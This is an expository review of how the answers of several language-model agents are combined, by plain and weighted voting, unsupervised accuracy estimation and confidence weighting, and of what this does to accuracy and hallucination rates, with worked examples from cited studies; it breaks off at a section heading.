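# Combining the disagreeing outputs of several language-model agents: vote counts, confidence weights and their effect on hallucination

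## How several answers become one, and what hallucination means

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its mistakes read as fluently as its correct answers, so a reader cannot pick them out by tone. One common remedy is to put the same question to several agents and use a rule to combine their answers into one. An agent here is a single language-model call or role that produces an answer, and several agents may run on the same model or on different ones. The rule may count or weight votes, let the agents revise one another's drafts, check their sources, or withhold an answer when the disagreement looks too serious.

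Developers want such a system to choose the right answer more often and to write fewer fabricated or unsupported claims. An exam score measures how often the answers are right. A doctor who acts on a generated case summary also needs its statements to be true, and a better exam score does not guarantee that.

### Why agents disagree

Even a single model can give conflicting answers to the same question. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word-piece, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so one early draw can change the rest of the answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a question about the target of Sotorasib, a cancer drug. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes names KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes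 KRAS G12D. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations and distinguish them from errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. Repeated sampling tends to expose confabulations because the answer keeps changing, but it does little to expose a misconception that the model repeats every time.

Separate models differ for more durable reasons. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists architecture, size, training data, training method and how each model splits text into tokens. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) finds that agents usually differ either by model family or by a role written into their instructions, such as critic, judge or software tester. Assigning roles is an easy way to get variety, but the agents may differ less than they appear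 to. For example, the panel of three medical specialists in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) is one model given three sets of instructions.

Agents may also disagree because they have read different things. Nineteen countries used the euro until Croatia joined in January 2023, and Bulgaria became the twenty-first in January 2026. An agent that retrieves a page from 2022 and one that retrieves a page from 2024 will give different totals, each faithful to its page. A vote between them only shows which page was retrieved more often. The system needs a rule for which source takes precedence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) calls this a conflict policy. One such policy is that retrieved documents override what the model learned in training.

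### The steps of combining

Chen and colleagues sort methods by when the combining happens. A router can pick one model before any model starts writing. Several models can pool their probabilities for each word-piece as they write. Or a system can combine complete answers, which requires no access to the models' internals.

To combine complete answers, a system generates them, groups those that mean the same, scores each group, and uses the scores to decide what to output. The simplest score is the size of the group, and choosing the largest group is a majority vote (strictly a plurality vote, when no group holds more than half). A weighted vote instead scores each group by adding up the weights of its agents. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) has one version that counts every vote equally and another that weights each vote by the estimated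 reliability of the model that cast it. Suppose three agents with a weight of 0.5 each answer B, and two agents with a weight of 0.9 each answer C. B wins the plain count by three to two, but C wins the weighted vote by 1.8 to 1.5. The sections on accuracy and on confidence discuss where such weights should come from.

At the output step, a system can select one of the existing answers, give several of them to a model that writes a new one, or abstain, which means withholding the answer or passing the question to a person. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) points out that a merged answer can differ from every input. This matters for hallucination because the merging model can introduce a claim that none of the agents made. Some designs restrict the merging model. In Jang and colleagues' study, the medical panel's moderator has instructions to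 keep only conclusions that at least two of the three specialists reached independently.

A system can also decide without collecting every answer. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) combined the same three models in different ways to judge whether a text contained a hallucination. Under majority voting, all three judged every text. Under what they call arbitration, two models judged first and the third judged only if they disagreed. For a yes-or-no question and a fixed trio, arbitration gives the same verdict as a majority vote but uses fewer model calls, since a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. Other designs give the arbitrating agent more power, including the power to overrule a majority. In the paper's confidence cascade, the strongest model decided alone unless its confidence fell below a threshold, in which case the text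 went to the next model.

### Letters, sentences and paragraphs

Grouping answers is trivial when five agents choose among A, B, C and D, because a program can just count the letters. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) notes that exact matching has worked well for multiple choice and for mathematics, where the final answer comes from a small set or reduces to a number. It fails on free text. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three different strings, so a literal count records a three-way tie even though the agents agree.

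Farquhar and colleagues group answers by meaning, putting two together if each entails the other. This test can be too strict. A model that was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" in one run and "1 October 1998" in others. The year does not entail the full date, so the method put the answers in separate groups and overestimated the model's uncertainty, which was slight. How finely answers should be grouped depends on the question.

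Ontalvilla and colleagues cluster answers without the pairwise test. They convert each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together, then output the answer nearest the centre of the largest cluster. Compared with picking an answer at random, this gained up to 17 percentage points on mathematics problems and up to 4 on programming tasks. On news summaries it gained about one point of ROUGE-1, a score for word overlap with a reference summary. Closeness is a looser criterion than mutual implication, so two sentences that differ only in a date may well fall in the same cluster.

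Paragraphs are harder to combine because two of them can agree on some points and conflict on others. Farquhar and colleagues found that they could not check GPT-4's biographies by regenerating sentences, because one run would describe the subject's family and the next the subject's profession. So they split each biography into separate factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. They treated a claim as suspect if the answers to its questions kept changing. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) counts claims more directly. It splits several long answers into small facts, clusters the facts across answers, and treats a fact as consistent if enough answers contain it.

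A vote can filter only what it counts. If agents vote on an answer letter, the vote does not filter the explanations they give with it.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is generated content that contradicts known facts or the supplied source, or that nothing available supports. The most widely used classification is that of Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, and its main types are easiest to grasp from examples:

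- Factual contradiction: a response credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone, which was Alexander Graham Bell's.
- Factual fabrication: a list of important twentieth-century inventions includes the "chromoflare device", which does not exist.
- Contradiction of a supplied source: a news report gives three attackers killed, and the summary of it gives four.
- Self-contradiction: a worked solution reaches 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3.

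The chromoflare device and the miscounted attackers come from the test items that Liu, Xue and colleagues assembled. Huang and colleagues also count disobeyed instructions as hallucinations, as when a model answers an English question that it was supposed to translate into Spanish. The definition above excludes this fault because a response can commit it without asserting anything false or unsupported.

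Researchers have not settled on one definition of hallucination, as *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges, so the same text can receive different hallucination rates. *HalluLens* (2025) reserves the word for text that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data, and treats truth about the world as a separate matter. By that definition, a model trained on text from 2022 that still says 19 countries use the euro is wrong but not hallucinating. Liu, Gangal and colleagues ask evaluators to name the reference they are judging against. In their example, a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where Holmes lives. If it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, its answer is true but contradicts the passage. They also label claims that nobody can check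 "unknown" instead of automatically calling them hallucinations, whereas Huang and colleagues would classify many such claims as fabrication.

In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" much more broadly, to include faulty plans, actions, perceptions, memories and messages between agents. The narrower sense is more useful for studying how to combine answers, because it concerns what a text asserts and each claim can be checked.

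### Why accuracy is not a hallucination rate

Accuracy on a benchmark is the share of questions on which the final answer matches the answer key. A hallucination rate is usually the share of claims, or of whole responses, that fail a check against facts or sources. A multiple-choice benchmark that scores only the chosen letter does not measure whether the claims in the response are true.

A correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) collected reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, from ten models on questions that the supplied text was enough to answer. It had people label each step as faithful to that text or not. Among traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. This figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the 437 traces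 in this test set were deliberately hard cases on which automatic judges had disagreed.

A false fact in a reasoning trace is weak evidence that the final answer is wrong. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) checked the facts in reasoning traces with the help of web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, the final answer was correct for 41.4% of the traces without a false fact and 26.4% of the traces with one. The gap was wider on another set, EntityQuestions, at 71.1% against 32.2%. Question difficulty may explain part of the gap, since hard questions make both invented facts and wrong answers more likely. Even among the SimpleQA-Verified traces with no false fact, nearly three in five ended in an answer that was not correct.

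Abstention pulls the measures further apart. A system that declines every question makes no false claims and scores zero for accuracy.

### The argument for agreement

According to Jang and colleagues, the intuition behind many multi-agent designs is "that errors are idiosyncratic and agreement filters them out". The argument that combining agents limits hallucination has four premises.

1. *The agents' errors scatter.* A plain majority vote relies on this. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) puts it in a phrase: "Correct answers cluster while errors disperse". *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives a calculation that shows how much hangs on it. Take a pool of responses to one question, 12 of them wrong; the published percentages imply that another eight are right. Draw nine at random and choose the most common answer. If the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer, the right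 one needs at least five of the nine places, and it wins 20.5% of the time. If the 12 are all different, two right responses are enough, and the right answer wins 97.8% of the time. The agents are exactly as accurate in both cases.

2. *Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.* Confidence is a number for how likely an answer is to be right, whether the model states it or a program measures it. Weighted votes and cascades that use it need discrimination: right answers must tend to get higher numbers than wrong ones. Liu, Xue and colleagues measure this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision carries more confidence than a randomly chosen error, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Calibration is a different property, the match between confidence and frequency. An agent that reports 70% on every question and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its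 confidence is useless for telling which answers to trust.

3. *Agents can find one another's errors.* Debate and review depend on it. An agent that reads a colleague's draft has to notice the false claim, and then has to replace it with something better without damaging the rest. Jang and colleagues treat finding an error and repairing it as distinct abilities, and a model may have one without the other.

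4. *A better final answer comes with better supported text.* Even if the scattering of errors, informative confidence and mutual checking all deliver more correct answers, the conclusion about hallucination does not follow until this link holds as well. Most evaluations of multi-agent systems, according to Jang and colleagues, score only the final answer, and readers often take a higher score as a sign that the whole output is more trustworthy.

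## Counting votes and weighting agents by their accuracy

The mathematics of majority voting goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet asked how often a jury would reach the correct verdict. His jury theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers and that each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the chance that the majority of an odd-numbered group is right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1. If p is below one half, that chance decreases and approaches 0.

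A panel of five shows both cases. The majority is right when three, four or five voters are right. If each voter has an accuracy of 0.7, the probabilities are:

- three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which voters are right. The total is about 0.84, so the panel is more accurate than its members. With an accuracy of 0.4, the total is about 0.32, so a single voter would be more accurate than the panel.

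Adding two voters to an odd-numbered group shows why one half is the dividing line. The new voters can change the result only if the majority leads by a single vote. In that case, the other votes cancel in pairs, and the remaining vote decides the result and is right with probability p. The two new voters then correct a wrong decision with probability (1 − p)p² and overturn a right one with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger exactly when p exceeds one half.

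Group accuracy can rise slowly as voters are added. List and Goodin (2001) calculated in *Epistemic Democracy* that when each voter has an accuracy of 0.6, the group reaches 0.75 with 11 members and 0.93 with 51. When each voter has an accuracy of 0.51, even a group of 1,001 reaches only 0.74.

The theorem depends on independence, and keeping the voters apart does not guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never influence one another may still have seen the same misleading evidence, and so tend to be wrong together. Language models trained on much the same text have this problem, as the section on shared errors describes. The theorem also assumes that all voters are equally accurate. When they are not, adding voters can make the group less accurate. For example, a majority vote of one agent with an accuracy of 0.9 and two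 with an accuracy of 0.6 is right only 79% of the time, less often than the best agent alone.

### Right answers that most voters miss

With more than two possible answers, the most common one can be right even though most voters are wrong, provided the wrong answers scatter, as in the calculation from *Which Answers Agree?*. Scattering can help even the five voters with an accuracy of 0.4. If no two wrong voters give the same answer, two correct votes are enough to win, and the panel's chance of being right rises from 32% to 66%.

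List and Goodin proved a general version. If voters choose independently and each is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, the right option is the most likely winner of a plurality vote, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the group grows. In one of their examples, each voter chooses among five options, picking the right one with probability 0.35, a particular wrong option with probability 0.20, and each of the other three with probability 0.15. The right option gets the most votes, without a tie, 88% of the time with 51 voters and 97% with 101.

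Panels of language models are usually much smaller than that. With 11 voters, the right option in this example wins outright only 51% of the time. In a small group, the right option can be the most likely winner and still usually fail to win outright. When List and Goodin gave each voter a 0.34 probability of choosing the right option and 0.33 of choosing each of two wrong ones, the right option won outright in 27% of votes among 11 people. The theorem doesn't apply when voters are more likely to choose a particular wrong answer than the right one.

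### Many samples of one model

The simplest panel is a single model that answers the same question many times. For any one question, these samples are close to independent because each is a random draw from the same distribution of answers. A plurality vote among them therefore converges on the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose a model answers one yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, an average of 50%. A majority vote among five samples raises its accuracy on the first question to 68% and lowers it on the second to 32%. With thousands of samples, the vote is almost always right on the first and almost always wrong on the second. The average stays at 50% throughout. Voting makes the model more consistent, and whether this helps depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains. As the number of samples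 grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is correct.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested this prediction on 13 open-weight models with teams of up to 30 agents. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time. In teams of 30, at least one agent had the right answer on 54.4% of the problems. Plurality voting achieved almost none of this potential gain, with teams of five scoring 34.1%. Across the tests, voting accuracy stayed within half a percentage point, on average, of the independent-draws model's prediction.

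The size of that result depends partly on the set-up. The prompts asked for the final answer first and a brief rationale afterwards, and the sampling settings allowed only moderate randomness. A model that reasons before it answers has a different distribution of answers. Perhaps the correct answer is then the most common one more often, and voting may help more. Voting will still converge on the most common answer, even when that answer is a misconception.

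Averaging has the same weakness when the answers are numbers. Fortuna and Bertalanič also gave the models Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities, and averaged the estimates on a logarithmic scale. The share of estimates within a factor of ten of the reference value rose from 31.6% with one agent to 33.4% with 30. About 87% of the squared error came from biases that all samples of a model shared, and averaging cannot remove those.

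### A weight from Bayes' rule

Agents that run on different models usually differ in accuracy, but a plain count gives their votes equal weight. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between hypotheses, shows how to weight the votes by accuracy instead.

Suppose the answer is either X or Y and both are equally likely before anyone votes. Agent i is right with probability pᵢ, whichever answer is true. Given the true answer, the agents' votes are independent. If X is true, the probability of seeing exactly the votes that came in is the product of pᵢ over the agents who said X, times the product of 1 − pᵢ over those who said Y. If Y is true, pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ change places. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds:

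odds of X against Y = (product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over X's voters) ÷ (product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over Y's voters)

Logarithms turn the products into sums. Each agent adds its log-odds weight, ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), to the total of the answer it chose, and the answer with the larger total is more probable. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state as a theorem that no other way of using the same votes is right more often under these assumptions. If X was more likely than Y to begin with, the system adds the logarithm of those prior odds to X's total.

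An agent with an accuracy of 0.5 gets a weight of zero because its vote is no more informative than a coin toss. An agent with an accuracy of 0.4 gets a negative weight, so its vote for X counts as evidence for Y. If all the agents are equally accurate and better than chance, their weights are equal and the weighted vote reduces to a plain count, which is then the best possible rule. Repeated samples of one model are equally accurate, so weighting them by accuracy cannot improve on the count.

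Shapley and Grofman give the example of five people with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. A majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best members alone. Weighting each vote by the log-odds of that person's accuracy raises this to 92.7%. With these weights, the two best members decide the outcome whenever they agree, with the other three breaking the tie when they disagree.

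An agent's weight depends only on its own accuracy, but its influence on the result also depends on the other agents' weights. In a trio with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the weights are about 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The third agent outweighs the other two together, so the best rule is to follow its answer. If the first agent's accuracy rises to 0.65, its weight becomes 0.62. Any two agents then outweigh the remaining one, and the best rule is a simple majority.

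### A worked conflict

Suppose three agents with an accuracy of 0.6 say X, and two agents with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.8 say Y. Three ways of adding up the votes give these totals:

| Rule | Total for X | Total for Y | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each vote once | 3 | 2 | X |
| Add the accuracies | 1.80 | 1.75 | X |
| Add the log-odds weights | 1.22 | 4.33 | Y |

The calculation is easier to follow with odds than with logarithms. The two agents who said Y have accuracies of 0.95 and 0.8, which are odds of 19 to 1 and 4 to 1 and multiply to 76 to 1. The three agents who said X each have odds of 1.5 to 1, which multiply to 3.375 to 1. Dividing 76 by 3.375 gives odds of about 22.5 to 1 in favour of Y, or a probability of about 96%.

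Adding raw accuracies fails because it gives credit for guessing. An agent with an accuracy of 0.6 is only slightly better than a coin toss, but its vote counts for 63% as much as that of an agent with an accuracy of 0.95. Under log-odds weights, it counts for 14% as much, so eight of the weaker agents would have to agree to outweigh the stronger one. Those eight would also have to make their errors independently, which copies of the same model with the same blind spot do not.

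The choice of Y is less sensitive to errors in the accuracy estimates than the odds attached to it are. If the best agent's true accuracy is 0.8 instead of 0.95, Y still wins, but at less than 5 to 1. An operator who uses the total as a probability therefore needs better estimates of accuracy than one who only wants the winner. The weight also grows without limit as accuracy approaches 1, so an agent that got 20 out of 20 test questions right, a measured accuracy of 1, would receive an infinite weight and always overrule the others. A common fix is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the agent's record, which turns 20 out of 20 into 21 out of 22 and gives a weight of about 3.

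### More than two options

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the weight to questions with K options. The derivation is the same, except that a wrong agent now has K − 1 wrong answers to choose from. If it picks each of them with equal probability, its vote carries a weight of

ln((K − 1) × p/(1 − p))

With two options, this weight is the ordinary log-odds weight. With K options, every agent's weight is higher by ln(K − 1), so the number of votes matters more. An agent that chooses among four options at random is right a quarter of the time and has a weight of zero.

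With four options and the same accuracies, the worked conflict gives X a total of 4.51 and Y a total of 6.53. Y still wins, but its odds against X fall from 22.5:1 to 7.5:1. The three weaker agents' agreement on X is now stronger evidence, because mistaken agents could have scattered over three wrong answers.

That reasoning holds only if mistaken agents spread their votes across the wrong options. Ai and colleagues randomly shuffle the order of the options for each question, which makes every wrong label equally likely on average over the whole set. But a plausible wrong answer that attracts three agents will attract them wherever it appears in the list, and the formula then treats their agreement as much stronger evidence than it is. Such shared errors violate another of the paper's assumptions, that the agents' votes are independent once the true answer is fixed.

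Ai and colleagues also relax that assumption. In an extended model, some questions are harder than others for every agent, and the votes need to be independent only within a single question. Each agent has an ability score, which serves as its weight. The model allows for agents that fail together on hard questions, but not for trick questions, because every agent must still be more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one on every question.

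### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The weights require each agent's accuracy, which one normally measures using questions with known answers. Without known answers, one can estimate accuracy from how often the agents agree with each other.

On a two-way question, two agents agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are x and y and their errors are independent, their agreement rate a satisfies

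2a − 1 = (2x − 1)(2y − 1)

Three agents give three such equations with three unknowns, which can be solved for the agents' accuracies without an answer key. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2x − 1 for agent A. So 2x − 1 is 0.8, and A's accuracy is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C.

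Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates, so the method has to assume that the agents are better than chance. It also overestimates the accuracy of agents that share errors. Suppose A is still right 90% of the time, but B and C are copies of one agent that is right 70% of the time. The copies agree on everything, so the equations estimate their accuracy at 100% and A's at 66%.

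Ai and colleagues have two procedures of this kind, OW-L and OW-I (OW stands for Optimal Weight). OW-L searches for the set of accuracies that best reproduces the observed agreement patterns across all pairs of agents and all options. OW-I first combines the answers by another label-free rule, then scores each agent against the results as a provisional answer key. Both then apply the K-option weight.

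A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a much older method in 1979. It starts with provisional answers, such as those from a majority vote, and uses them to estimate how often each agent gives each possible answer, depending on which answer is true. It then uses Bayes' rule to recompute the probability of each answer to every question, re-estimates the agents' rates from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

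The Dawid-Skene method keeps a table of error rates for each agent, so it can correct for an agent's tendency to favor one verdict. For example, a judge might flag 95% of the texts that contain a hallucination but also 40% of the sound ones. A flag from this judge multiplies the odds of a hallucination by only 2.4 (0.95 divided by 0.40), while a pass multiplies the odds that the text is sound by 12 (0.60 divided by 0.05). A single accuracy figure would give both verdicts the same weight.

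The probabilities these methods produce are less reliable than the answers they choose. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, compared the probabilities with how often the answers were correct in 39 sets of human judgments and in panels of language models. The Dawid-Skene method tended to be overconfident, while the winning answer's share of the votes, read as a probability, tended to be too low. For example, if five independent voters, each with an accuracy of 0.7, split four to one, the vote share is 80%, but by Bayes' rule the majority has a 93% chance of being right.

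Language models departed from this pattern in one test, in which Singer and colleagues asked a panel of people and a panel of models whether one short text follows from another. For the people, the vote share differed from the true frequency by 16.9 percentage points on average and the Dawid-Skene probability by 6.8. For the models, the vote share differed by only 1.5 points and the Dawid-Skene probability by 8.9. Shared errors would explain the reversal. If the models tend to make mistakes together, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent voters, so the vote share, which is underconfident for independent voters, may be about right for the models.

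### The Surprisingly Popular rule

Weights cannot help when most of a crowd believes the same falsehood and nobody knows who the experts are. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a rule for this situation. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

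One example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes and expect most others to say yes too. Those who know the right answer also expect a lot of yes votes, because they know the mistake is common. Suppose people predict 75% yes votes on average, but only 60% actually vote yes. The rule selects "no", even though it lost the vote, because it got 40% when people expected 25%. According to MIT, where the method originated, it made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence.

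Ai and colleagues adapted the Surprisingly Popular rule to language models without asking the models to predict each other's answers. They use the agents' answers to many questions to calculate how often agent i gives each answer when agent j gives its current answer. Averaging these frequencies over the other agents gives agent i's expected vote. The rule subtracts the expected votes from the actual ones and picks the answer with the largest surplus. The adaptation loses one advantage of the original rule, which works on a single question with no track record.

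They also built a reversed version, Inverse Surprising Popularity, which calculates the expected vote as if each of the other agents had given an answer other than its actual one. With two options, and as long as no agent favours a particular label, the inverse rule is a weighted vote in which each agent's weight is its average rate of agreement with the others. Under the same conditions, the original rule weights each agent by its average rate of disagreement.

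In an example from the paper, two of four agents are always right and the other two answer by coin toss. If both coin-tossers are wrong, the vote is tied at two each. The reliable agents always agree with each other and agree with the coin-tossers half the time, so each has an average agreement rate of two thirds, while each coin-tosser's rate is one half. Under the inverse rule, the right answer therefore gets a total weight of 1.33 and wins against 1.00 for the wrong one. Under the original rule, the right answer gets only 0.67 and loses to 1.00. Over all possible votes, the inverse rule is always right, a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right seven times in eight, and the original rule is right three times in four.

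The two rules suit opposite kinds of groups. The inverse rule gives more weight to agents that often agree, which is justified when the agents' errors are independent, because agents that often agree are then probably both right. But if they agree because they share a misconception, the inverse rule gives that misconception extra weight.

### Results with language models

Ai and colleagues tested these rules on three sets of questions. UltraFeedback supplied 56,380 pairs of chatbot responses, and the models had to pick the better response in each pair. MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, supplied 109,820 questions. The third set came from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. The models had to predict whether each of 11,785 women would listen to her next message for at least ten seconds. The models were told to answer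 with a letter and no explanation, so the results concern accuracy and not hallucination.

The main panel consisted of GPT-4o, Phi-4 and mid-sized models from the Qwen and Llama families, all now well behind the frontier. The table below gives the panel's accuracy in per cent. The two ways of estimating accuracies without an answer key gave identical results here, so they share a column.

| Question set | Majority vote | Estimated weights | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Best single model |
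|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.21 | 73.66 | 73.26 | 73.14 |
| MMLU | 89.32 | 90.37 | 90.01 | 91.02 |
| ARMMAN | 85.24 | 85.78 | 85.78 | 85.32 |

The Dawid-Skene method came between majority voting and the estimated weights on all three sets, with 73.08%, 90.10% and 85.49%.

Estimated weights beat the plain vote count in every comparison, and the datasets are large enough to rule out chance. The gains are small, partly because the choice of rule can change the answer only where the agents disagree, which on MMLU was 31% of the questions. The gains are also net of new errors. On UltraFeedback, the weights corrected 2,545 of the majority's errors and introduced 1,727.

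On MMLU, the best single model did better than any way of combining the four. Ai and colleagues do not consider this a fair comparison, because finding the best model requires an answer key and their methods don't. Their objection is reasonable for someone labelling data from scratch, but an operator with even a modest set of questions with known answers could probably find the best model and use it alone, at a quarter of the cost.

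The MMLU result also casts doubt on the assumptions. Under the paper's theorem, a correctly weighted vote is more accurate than any single agent unless one agent's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined, and no model on this panel was that far ahead. In a simulation with four independent agents, four options and accuracies from 0.6 to 0.9, ideal weights reached 94.9%, five points above the best agent. The real panel scored 0.65 points below its best member. Poor estimates of accuracy could explain some of that shortfall, but shared errors are the more likely cause.

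Ai and colleagues also ran a harder test, using only the 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. Majority voting got 17.23% of these right, estimated weights 24.79%, and Inverse Surprising Popularity 18.66%. The weights help here too, chiefly because they can break a tie between two right and two wrong votes in favour of the stronger pair, but they still leave about three quarters of the questions wrong. When three models choose the same wrong option, the fourth can outvote them only if its weight exceeds their combined weight.

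Weighting helps most when a panel mixes strong and weak agents. One experiment replaced strong models with weaker relatives in every combination, giving 16 panels, and ran each panel on the three datasets. OW-L beat majority voting in 47 of the 48 cases. Its largest gain was on ARMMAN, where it raised the accuracy of a panel of Phi-4 and three weak models from 70.10% to 84.30%. Three other panels that included Phi-4 also scored exactly 84.30%, which suggests that the weights let Phi-4 alone determine the panel's answers. OW-I failed to give Phi-4 this control and scored 68.53% on the same panel, below majority voting. Two reasonable ways of estimating accuracy without an answer key can therefore give the same agents very different weights.

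The paper's theory predicts that the original Surprisingly Popular rule has a smaller expected margin for the right answer than majority voting. On MMLU it did worse than majority voting with all 16 panels, as predicted, but on UltraFeedback it did better with 15 of them. It may have done better there because some models favour a label regardless of its content. GPT-3.5, for instance, chose option A in 76% of the ARMMAN cases. The rule corrects for this by subtracting the votes a label usually gets.

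Adding agents did not help in these experiments. When Ai and colleagues pooled all eight models, majority voting on MMLU fell from 89.32% to 87.19%, and the better of the two weighted votes fell from 90.37% to 88.64%. If the weights are correct and the agents' errors are independent, an extra agent cannot lower accuracy, because the rule gives each agent only as much weight as its accuracy warrants. Here the weights reduced the loss from the weaker models but did not eliminate it.

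All of these methods give an agent the same weight on every question. A model that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only 60% of the time on organic chemistry, and its vote there counts for far more than it should. In theory the weight can vary from one answer to the next, since Dietrich showed in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* that a similar result holds when people submit degrees of belief instead of votes.

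## Using stated or measured confidence as a weight

Unlike an accuracy weight, a confidence weight can differ from one answer to the next, so an agent could have less influence on the questions where it is guessing. This works only if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Only some confidence scores meet this condition, and the same kind of score can meet it in one experiment but not in another.

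### Where the number comes from

The main sources of confidence differ in how much access to the model they require:

- *A stated number.* The prompt asks the agent for an answer and a confidence, for instance from 0 to 10. This needs nothing but text, so it works with any model.
- *Token probabilities.* The software reads the probabilities that the model assigned to the word-pieces (tokens) it wrote. For a multiple-choice question, this can be the probability of the chosen letter. For a long solution, it is usually some average. Many deployed systems do not expose these probabilities.
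- *A self-check.* A second prompt shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct. The score is the probability that the model gives to "true", often written P(True).
- *Agreement among samples.* The system draws several answers from one model and measures their spread, usually as entropy, which is zero when all samples agree and highest when they scatter evenly.
- *Ratings by other agents.* A critic or a panel of graders scores the answer.
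- *A probe.* A small classifier reads the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to each word-piece, and estimates whether the answer is right. Training a probe takes access to the model's internals and examples with known answers.

A degree of membership in a category such as "well supported" is a different kind of score, which the next section covers.

A model's stated confidence can differ greatly from the probability it assigns to the same answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with the probability of the chosen option in 30 open models, using at most 200 questions from each of eight classification tasks. Across individual answers, the correlation averaged only 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Criticism, praise and irrelevant text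 at the start of the prompt each raised the stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the internal probability. Rewording a prompt may therefore change the weights in a vote without making any answer more reliable.

### Calibration and discrimination

The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's mean confidence and its share of right answers. An agent that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an error of zero, but a confidence-weighted vote among five such agents gives the same result as a plain count because every vote has the same weight.

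Another agent is right half the time, and it reports 99% confidence when it is right and 95% when it is wrong. It is grossly overconfident, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, is therefore 1. Using the raw scores as weights would barely change a vote, because 0.99 and 0.95 are nearly equal, so a system has to spread the scores further apart first.

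Good calibration and good discrimination do not guarantee that confidence weights will improve a vote. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. A model reports 90% confidence in every answer to an easy question and 40% in every answer to a hard one, and its answers are right at those rates. Its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is about 0.77, but all samples for any one question have the same weight, so confidence never changes the winner. Such a score could help a system decide when to abstain, but a weighted vote needs scores that discriminate among answers to the same question.

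Calibration matters more when the votes come from different models. Suppose one model reports 95% confidence on every answer and is right 60% of the time, while two others report 70% and are right 70% of the time. Log-odds weighting gives the first model a weight of 2.94 and the other two 0.85 each. The least accurate model therefore outweighs the other two combined, and its answer wins every disagreement. Constant overconfidence does less damage among samples of a single model because it inflates all the weights alike.

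### ReConcile and the problem of high scores

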